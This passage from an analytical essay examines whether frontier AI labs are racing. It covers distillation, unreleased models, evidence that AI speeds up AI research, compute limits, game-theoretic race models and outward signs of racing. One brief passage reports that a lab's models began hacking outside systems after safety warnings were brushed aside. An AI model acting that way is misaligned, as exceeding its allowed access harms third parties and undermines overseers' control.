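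Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means training their own models on a leading model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures indicate the labs' demand for Claude's answers but don't measure how much their models improved. Distillation requires access to the leading model, and copying alone is unlikely to make a follower's model better than the leader's.

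### Models that labs keep to themselves

Public comparisons count from the day a lab releases a model, which may be long after the lab finished it. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in June. A follower finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The public lag is four months, but the follower was eight months behind. In general, the true lag is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own.

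If both labs wait equally long, the error disappears. A follower probably waits less, because it has fewer secrets to protect and its model soon loses value. Tech Jack Solutions, describing Epoch's work, says unpublished models are one reason open models may be more than four months behind.

Leaving out unreleased models can also hide a change in the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise steady pace. Adding more of Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI helping to build better AI.)

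A lab can use an unreleased model for its own research while rivals can neither buy nor distil it. Rivals also miss out on hints about what to try, like the one DeepSeek got from o1's release. If automated research makes a lead grow, it could therefore start growing well before public tests show it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

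METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

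Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, part of Anthropic's lead is knowledge that rivals lack and could use, and secrecy helps preserve that lead.

The assessment compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show whether the company is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. The rivals may be improving more slowly, but METR gives two other possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or other labs may tune their models more closely to the tests.

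OpenAI has measured how much research its agents can do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often agents finished the tasks its researchers gave them without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) report these results:

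| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have learned to give agents the jobs they do well. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when writing the code that runs models for users. If a lab went from splitting its requests evenly between those two jobs to making 90 percent of them monitoring, average success would rise from 52 to 74 percent even if the agents didn't improve.

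A higher success rate also may not speed up progress by the same amount, because the remaining human work may still limit the overall pace. When OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra in interviews, they credited those ideas to people. They said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That would be a more important change than faster monitoring, but the claim rests on the researchers' own accounts.

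Anthropic uses a different measure. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings. The two companies' percentages therefore can't show which is ahead. They suggest that both are automating research quickly, and if so, neither may be gaining much on the other.

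An outside test lets researchers compare different labs' models on the same work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, the model under test decided what to try. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments on a single Nvidia chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

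Each model's score measured how little computing it needed to match an expert's result. If the expert took 40 hours of chip time and the model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

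The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' results, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without the same acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the research literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

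TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that skill by asking models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time. But TASTE measures agreement, and a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes be right.

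The models in TasteVal were on general release, so followers could buy the same help unless the terms of sale forbade it. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Help this cheap might even speed up diffusion. But if efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a lab that keeps a model to itself for six months has one four times as efficient for research as the best its rivals can buy.

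### Does a shortage of computing power hold research back?

AI can design experiments faster than people can, but a lab still needs chips to run them. If chips are the scarcest input, an AI that is better at research adds less to a lab's lead, and the labs with the most chips should pull ahead.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large this effect is. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of the training methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so that

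speed of improvement = √(labour × experiment computing).

With the same number of chips, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Because people use up the easiest ideas first, Cotra thinks the labour needed by now may be about ten times the old amount. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, began with Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Kwa's figure is a minimum and covers only coding agents, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's.

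On Cotra's assumptions, a shortage of chips removes most of the benefit of extra labour but never stops progress. A hundred times the labour would still make methods improve ten times as fast. If we assume more strictly that every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, then once the chips are fully used, more researchers only add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

Jaffe and Sherburn apply their results to *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, in which Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ask when better AI would be enough to keep progress going by itself. In that model, this requires a gain of 8 points on Epoch's index to multiply research effort by about 3.4. The speed-ups that labs have reported imply that such a gain only doubles research effort.

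That estimate leaves out that AI gets better at choosing experiments, which yields more research from the same chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn add this effect, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the return to better researchers. But this assumes a lab has automated all its research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending.

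Their other calculation uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Under one forecaster's assumptions, better choice of experiments is enough on its own to keep progress accelerating in 51 percent of simulations. Using the TasteVal trend raises that to 88 percent and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. This calculation assumes that a trend covering less than a year of small experiments also applies to the far larger ones at frontier labs.

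OpenAI's own data are more consistent with a shortage of chips. In a September report with the same main title as the November one, OpenAI called computing a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, but the company had also added a lot of computing, so we can't tell from the record how much was due to agents. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra that month, experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing in the following week. If chips had been plentiful, fewer of those experiments would have been waiting.

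In a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep its coding agents, but only 30 percent of its computing power. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that researchers find computing power harder to spare than colleagues.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is. The public evidence suggests that a shortage of chips has reduced the acceleration but not prevented it. If that continues, a lab would need both better models and enough chips in order to extend its lead over rivals.

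### When faster progress widens a lead

Even if AI research is accelerating, a leader extends its lead only if its rivals don't speed up in the same way. If two labs each improve by 14 points a year and one starts four months behind, the gap between them is about 4.7 points. If the leader then doubles its pace, the gap a year later depends on when the follower doubles its own.

| What happens | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
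|---|---|---|
| Neither lab speeds up | 4.7 points | 4 months |
| Both double their pace at once | 4.7 points | 2 months |
| The follower doubles its pace four months after the leader | 9.3 points | 4 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 18.7 points | 8 months |

In the third case, the leader is further ahead in capability but has no more time than before to make its lead permanent. The labs diverge in both measures only in the last case, where the leader also gains time.

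The public figures look most like the third case, because open models' lag has stayed at roughly three to five months while progress at the frontier has sped up. This evidence is weak because the figures leave out unreleased models. They also compare closed labs mainly with open-weight developers, so they don't show how much Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are gaining on each other.

A better test would give each leading lab's best internal model the same private tasks every three months, dating each model from the day the lab finished training it. If the gap between first and second place grew in both points and months for a year, the leader would be pulling away. An assessment like METR's at two or more labs would show whether they were accelerating equally. The assessment should also record how much computing each lab uses for research, since a lab with more chips could pull ahead without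 making better use of AI.

Repeating TasteVal with unreleased models would show whether the leader's private research assistant was improving faster than the assistants available to its rivals. Revenue is a less useful measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold, but a lab can gain customers through its products or prices without widening its technical lead.

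OpenAI has proposed that labs publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up their research. An outside evaluator would make these figures more reliable, because a lab may judge its own progress differently than an outsider would. METR, for example, thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator could report only the gaps and growth rates, so labs wouldn't have to reveal the methods behind them.

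## Does a shared risk of disaster slow the rivals down?

A lab that speeds up to get ahead may also raise the risk of a disaster that ends every lab's profits, including its own. That gives it a reason to be careful, but only if slowing down would make the disaster less likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides once, at the start, how much safety to give up for speed.

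Suppose two equally skilled teams compete for a prize of 100. A careful team's AI is safe 95 percent of the time and a hasty team's is safe 75 percent of the time, but a hasty team beats a careful one nine times out of ten. A disaster leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, each can expect 47.5. A team that hurries alone can expect 67.5, and its careful rival 9.5. So both hurry, and each can expect only 37.5.

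The danger slows the teams down more if the loser also does well. If a team gets 60 when its rival wins safely, it can expect 76 if both are careful and 73 if it hurries alone. So each team prefers to be careful if it trusts the other to be careful too.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams, or making them more hostile to each other, can increase the danger. More information about each other's abilities can also increase it, because teams that know they are almost level in ability have the most to gain from cutting corners on safety.

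### When one firm cannot reduce the danger

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which the size of the disaster has no effect on when firms deploy their AI. The risk enters every firm's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a firm compares deploying now with waiting. This makes sense if a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, because the firm then faces the same risk whether or not it waits, and only the prize depends on its choice.

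*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) argues that firms may race even when they expect a net loss. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two firms 200, and the first to build AGI safely wins 100. The risk of disaster is 30 percent if one firm races and 35 percent if both do. A firm that stays out while its rival races expects to lose 60. If it also races, it expects to lose 70 from a disaster but gain 32.5 from its chance of the prize, for a net loss of 37.5. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if neither did. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, suggests in an article about the paper that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and still build it as fast as they can.

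In both cases the danger fails to slow a firm down because the firm can do little about it alone. A firm may slow down if its rivals can see it do so and respond.

### Racing ahead of safety

Fudenberg and Koh model such responses in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and public preparedness, rises at a speed g, a fraction of the firms' full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike, at a rate called the hazard.

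Suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 15 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, so α − β is 0.05. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. If g is 0.6 and both advance along the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow by 3 percent a year without any danger. Racing adds 2 points of growth, so the two firms together are worse off racing if it carries a constant hazard above 2 percent a year.

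In general, with a discount rate r and a hazard h, a firm earning 1 a year at the start can expect a total of

1/(r − g(α − β)) from joint pacing and 1/(r + h − (α − β)) from joint racing.

Joint pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard h is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.02 here. With a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing is worth 14.3, while racing is worth 16.7 at a hazard of 1 percent and 12.5 at 3 percent.

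This comparison says which joint outcome is better for the firms, but they may not reach it. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm can improve by changing its own. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges, which for these numbers are:

| Hazard per year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| 2% to 6% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 6% | Pacing only |

A firm's decision to slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the firm is at the threshold and slightly ahead. Slowing from full speed to 60 percent reduces its profit growth by 6 points. If the rival will slow down too, the firm regains 4 points because the rival's progress hurts it less. That leaves a net loss of 2 points, so a hazard just above 2 percent can be enough to sustain pacing. If the rival will race regardless, the firm regains nothing, and slowing is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard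 of more than (1 − g)α, or 6 percent.

Between 2 and 6 percent, both firms would prefer pacing but could still end up racing, as in the stag hunt described earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed that preference in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so."

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms can then move faster without danger. If g rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 1 and 3 percent. But firms already far above the threshold may no longer benefit from waiting. At a hazard of 4 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, two level firms would pause for up to about four years while safety caught up. If safety needed longer, they would keep racing, because their existing systems would remain dangerous throughout the pause.

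### Hidden progress

Two firms can keep to a slower pace if each threatens to race when the other breaks the arrangement, but the threat only works if they can detect a breach. In one version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period, until it deploys its new system. A firm that secretly races for a year gets 0.4 years of progress ahead before its rival can react.

With the numbers above and a hazard of 2.5 percent, pacing can survive a delay of up to 22 months. If the hazard is 2.1 percent, the limit is about four months. Below 2 percent, even visible pacing fails, and above 6 percent, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the labs, as METR has done at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. That would be most useful when the hazard is only just high enough for both firms to prefer pacing.

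### Slow news and low trust

Fudenberg and Koh make different assumptions in *Racing to Ruin*. A firm that stops cannot restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well.

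This reasoning can fail if news travels slowly or if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Take the same profit rates and discount rate, with a hazard of 20 percent a year while either firm is developing. News of a stop takes two years on average to reach the other firm. The possible outcomes are then worth the following to a firm, in years of current profit:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
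| Both stop now | 10 |
| It stops, and its rival stops on hearing the news | 6.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 4 |
| It stops, and its rival never does | 2.5 |

Stopping first is worth the risk only if the firm thinks there is more than a 36 percent chance that its rival will respond. If news takes six months, the threshold falls to 24 percent. Even with instant news, it is 20 percent, because monitoring can't stop a rival that is determined to continue. If news takes more than ten years, racing until disaster is an equilibrium even between firms that trust each other completely.

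Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can also make cooperation harder. Suppose the firms agree to stop on a certain date, and each thinks there is an even chance that the other is the kind that never stops. If the news takes six years to arrive, the agreement can hold because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes four and a half years, each firm prefers to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than three and three quarter years, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

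These delays are much longer than any lab could keep a halt secret, so in this example a lack of trust is the greater obstacle. If the hazard were lower or progress more profitable, monitoring would have to be faster.

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is compatible with these results. In their model, teams choose once and cannot react, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. Monitoring helps in Fudenberg and Koh's models because a firm can decide whether to hold back based on whether its rival does. An evaluator who reports only how capable each lab's models are could therefore do harm if the labs cannot respond by slowing down.

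### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Gan's model, described earlier, follows three labs from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A disaster would destroy the value of all three labs. Gan measures the gap between racing and cooperation by comparing the race with a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab at the level that maximizes their combined payoff.

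| | Computing used for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Racing labs go faster than the common rule because each lab is rewarded for arriving first and because each ignores the danger to its rivals. Gan calls this ignored danger the hazard externality.

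How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share is 65 percent. The causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take more risks for the same prize.

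When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 69 percent if the contest is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, so by that measure the hazard externality is the larger cause.

In this model, if one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, it achieves only about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. Its rivals cut their own research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Requiring all labs to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing lowers the chance only to 54 percent, because the labs respond by putting more into capability research, which cancels part of the benefit. The same safety effort under a common rule lowers the chance to 4 percent.

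Perfectly open research would slow the labs as much as the common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all the labs forward. Gan shows that a lab would then weigh the benefits and dangers of speed in the same proportion as the group does. Releasing a model's weights months after finishing it falls well short of this. The delay gives the publisher a head start, private research brings back the reason to race, and publication helps foreign rivals whom Gan's model leaves out.

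### How far to trust these figures

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes the size of the prize. Gan set the contest sensitivity to produce an assumed racing speed, so the percentages are not evidence that labs are racing.

When the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest sensitivity reproduces the assumed behaviour. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also means spending longer with dangerous systems, and in a short, intense period the second effect is stronger. If Gan keeps the contest sensitivity at its original value, labs race even faster.

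The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. The danger is then too small to slow labs to the assumed pace, even if speed doesn't help them win the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not specific to full-speed development, which Gan expects to be riskier. Still, someone who accepts them has little reason to accept Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters.

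### More rivals

When there are more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the total danger. In Gan's model, each lab puts 11 percent of its computing into capability research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

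This assumes that, at a given pace of work, the total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab adds its own danger, labs don't necessarily work faster as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk when the number of firms is below that level and increases it when the number is above. With few firms, extra resources can go toward safety work as well as faster development, so restricting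 computing power could increase the risk.

The models differ on whether rivals slow down when one firm does. In UChicago Harris's account, competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps without winning when there are three labs, or more than eight times when there are four. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. A lab that hopes to lead by example therefore needs to know how its rivals value the prize, which they have little reason to disclose.

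### Releasing a system too soon

The danger may also come from releasing a system before testing it properly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release their AI now, or test it first and release it later. A firm pays for part of any harm its own product causes and can withdraw the product once the harm is clear.

Suppose two firms each have a product with a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 100 in each of two periods if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 450. Testing would reveal any fault, and releasing a product without testing loses 10 on average in the first period. But if only one firm releases early and both products prove safe, that firm keeps 65 percent of the market in the second period instead of half.

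If faults in the two products are unrelated, both are safe 64 percent of the time, so the extra 15 percent of the market is worth 9.6. That is less than 10, so a firm waits if its rival does. If the products always have the same faults, both are safe 80 percent of the time, so the advantage is worth 12 and the firm releases early. Building similar systems can therefore make firms less careful, because a firm whose own product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and a head start is valuable against a safe rival.

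A rival's early release can also change a firm's decision. Suppose the two products' faults are unrelated and the rival has already released. Releasing untested would cost the firm 5 on average, because the two firms would share the first period's sales and liability. Waiting would give up a market advantage worth 9.6, so the firm releases too, even though both would have waited if each had been sure that the other would. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

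When tests are poor and products are likely to share faults, firms may instead release later than would be best for them jointly, because each wants its rival to release first and reveal the dangers. As products become more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other, and eventually none releases an untested product. These results apply to harm that a company can survive and correct, and less to a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

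### Does slowing down remove the danger?

The effect of greater danger depends largely on what happens after a firm stops development. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research eventually catches up and makes existing systems safe. In the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends as soon as development stops. In both, greater danger encourages restraint because the firms can escape it.

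Fudenberg and Koh also consider a permanent danger that remains at its current level after the firms stop. A firm then continues as long as the growth in its profit from further progress is greater than

(increase in hazard)/(discount rate + current hazard).

Suppose another year of progress raises profit by 7 percent but permanently adds 1 percentage point to the annual risk of disaster, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If there is no risk yet, profit must rise by 0.01/0.10, or 10 percent, to offset the added risk, so the firm stops. If the annual risk is already 10 percent, the firm has less expected future profit to lose, so a rise of 0.01/0.20, or 5 percent, is enough and the firm continues.

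*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that people who face a greater existential risk become more impatient and invest less in reducing it. Warnings about AI could therefore make labs more reckless if they came to believe that disaster was likely whatever they did, though the warnings could also make labs more careful if a pause would make existing systems safer.

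All these models also treat labs as businesses that weigh only their own gains and losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about society's losses would find pacing easier to sustain. The models may overstate how much labs would race if their leaders care about the public, though those leaders would still have to convince their rivals that they care.

There is little experimental evidence on whether danger restrains people. In the two-player game by Fernández Domingos and Han described earlier, the risk of a setback fell on the player who made the unsafe moves. That should deter people more than a danger they share with a rival, yet the results did not support the hypothesis about the level of risk. Players responded more clearly to their opponent's last move. This fits models in which a firm's restraint depends on its rival's better than models in which a great enough danger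 is sufficient to restrain firms.

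## Signs that competition has turned into a race

Outsiders can see what a lab spends, when it releases models, what it promises, and which promises it withdraws. Some of this conduct shows whether the lab gives up things it values to move faster. Outsiders can't see how much the lab expects to gain by coming first, or what its leaders think their rivals will do.

A sign is useful only if it is much more likely in a race than in ordinary competition. The odds of a race after seeing a sign equal the odds before, multiplied by

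(chance of the sign in a race)/(chance of the sign in ordinary competition).

Heavy spending by labs is clearly a weaker sign of a race than a lab dropping a safety test because a rival has dropped it, since heavy spending is also likely under ordinary competition. The following percentages are invented to illustrate the difference, and they assume that a race and ordinary competition start out equally likely. If heavy spending has a 95 percent chance of occurring in a race and an 80 percent chance in an ordinary fast-growing market, observing it raises the chance of a race only from 50 to 54 percent. If dropping a safety test to match a rival has a 60 percent chance of occurring in a race and a 10 percent chance otherwise, observing it raises the chance of a race from 50 to 86 percent.

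| Sign | Ordinary competition predicts | Racing predicts | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for research | Less as paying customers need more | A high share even when customers are waiting | Research that will pay off later |
| Spending ahead of revenue | Spending follows expected demand | Spending rises because rivals' spending does | Over-optimistic forecasts |
| Prices below cost | Short introductory offers | Long losses that would end if rivals' did | Expected falls in running costs |
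| Time for safety tests | As long as the lab thinks it needs | Less when a rival is about to release | Faster, automated tests |
| Safety promises | They hold whatever rivals do | They lapse or depend on rivals | Promises that proved impractical |
| Models kept for internal use | Quick release, to earn money | The best models go to research first | Safety concerns or too few chips |
| Reaction to a rival's release | A better product or a lower price | Other work and safety checks give way | Ordinary changes of priority |

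### Spending and computing power

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

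High spending doesn't by itself show that companies are racing, because a company without rivals might spend as much. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will bring in 30 a year for five years. It makes a profit of 50, so a company would build it even without rivals. If it will bring in only 15 a year, it loses 25, and a company would build it only if it expected to lose more by letting a rival get ahead. Only the company that builds at a loss is racing, but the two data centres look the same from outside.

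To distinguish a race from ordinary competition, we would have to know whether the companies would cut their spending if their rivals did, and we can't tell that from spending totals. The totals also include a lot of computing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent to other businesses, which has little to do with who builds the best model.

The labs' finances are mixed. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Karpf notes, however, that Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row. At least one frontier lab was therefore competing without losing money, which is hard to reconcile with a race so intense that competitors spend as much as the prize is worth.

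Securities filings are better evidence than executives' essays, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf adds that the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The $30 trillion is the size of the market, though, not the prize spread. An estimate in a filing of how much revenue the company expected to lose by falling six months behind would be far more informative.

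The share of computing power that a lab uses for research helps show whether it is racing, because moving chips from customers to research gives up current income for speed. Gan's model uses an assumed research share of 50 percent. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and about $2 billion on computing to serve customers. Even without rivals, a young company might spend more on research than on serving customers if it expected its next model to earn much more than its current one.

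A lab's use of spare chips is more revealing. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in September, other experiments soon used most of the freed chips, so the restriction did little to reduce OpenAI's total research computing.

### Prices below cost

A lab can lose money overall without selling below cost, which here means charging less than the computing for each sale costs. Suppose a batch of questions costs $2 in computing to answer, and its share of the training bill is $3. At a price of $4, the lab loses $1 overall, but each sale still contributes $2 towards training. Ordinary competition can push prices that low. At a price of $1, the lab loses money on every sale even before training costs, which makes sense only if it expects to gain something later, such as customers who stay.

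Free chatbots fit the second case, but so do free samples in industries where nobody is racing. The recent fall in token prices could reflect cheaper computing, a shift to cheaper models or a price war. Anthropic's profits suggest its prices cover its costs on average. To judge the other labs, we would need to know what each product costs to serve and whether they would raise prices if their rivals did.

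### Faster releases and shorter tests

The time between releases is a poor sign of a race on its own, because labs can release models more often when they make progress faster. AI now writes much of their code, and they can release several improved versions of one large model.

The time a lab allows for safety tests is a better sign of a race. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers got less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4.

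Testing can get shorter without getting worse. If a lab thinks a new model needs 60 days of testing and better software halves that to 30, releasing the model after 30 days gives up no safety, but releasing it after 10 skips two thirds of the work. Outsiders should therefore compare the time a lab took with the time its own safety staff asked for. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies partly on automated tests, so some of the reduction in its testing time may be harmless.

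Staff warnings help distinguish the two cases. Basu recounts a New York Times report from September 29, 2026, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This suggests that at least some staff thought the company was taking too little care. It doesn't show that executives dismissed the warnings because of rivals, since managers also ignore warnings at companies that aren't in a race. Messages that mentioned a competitor's release date would be much stronger evidence.

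Rivals' releases have caused alarm at both Google and OpenAI. In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Three years later, after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put off work on advertising and other products so they could improve ChatGPT.

Companies in ordinary competition also reassign staff when a rival does well. OpenAI delayed revenue by postponing advertising, but that was not a cut in safety. Training a frontier model takes months, so a lab that responds to a rival within two weeks must be releasing something it had nearly finished, and testing is one of the few steps it can still shorten. Comparing the planned and actual test periods after each "code red" would show whether the labs shortened testing.

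### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of the leading labs' safety policies allow the lab to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases unsafe AI. These conditions are among the clearest signs of racing. A carmaker, by comparison, doesn't announce that it may relax its crash tests if a competitor starts selling unsafe cars.

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the adjustment clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of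 its approach to the most serious risks.

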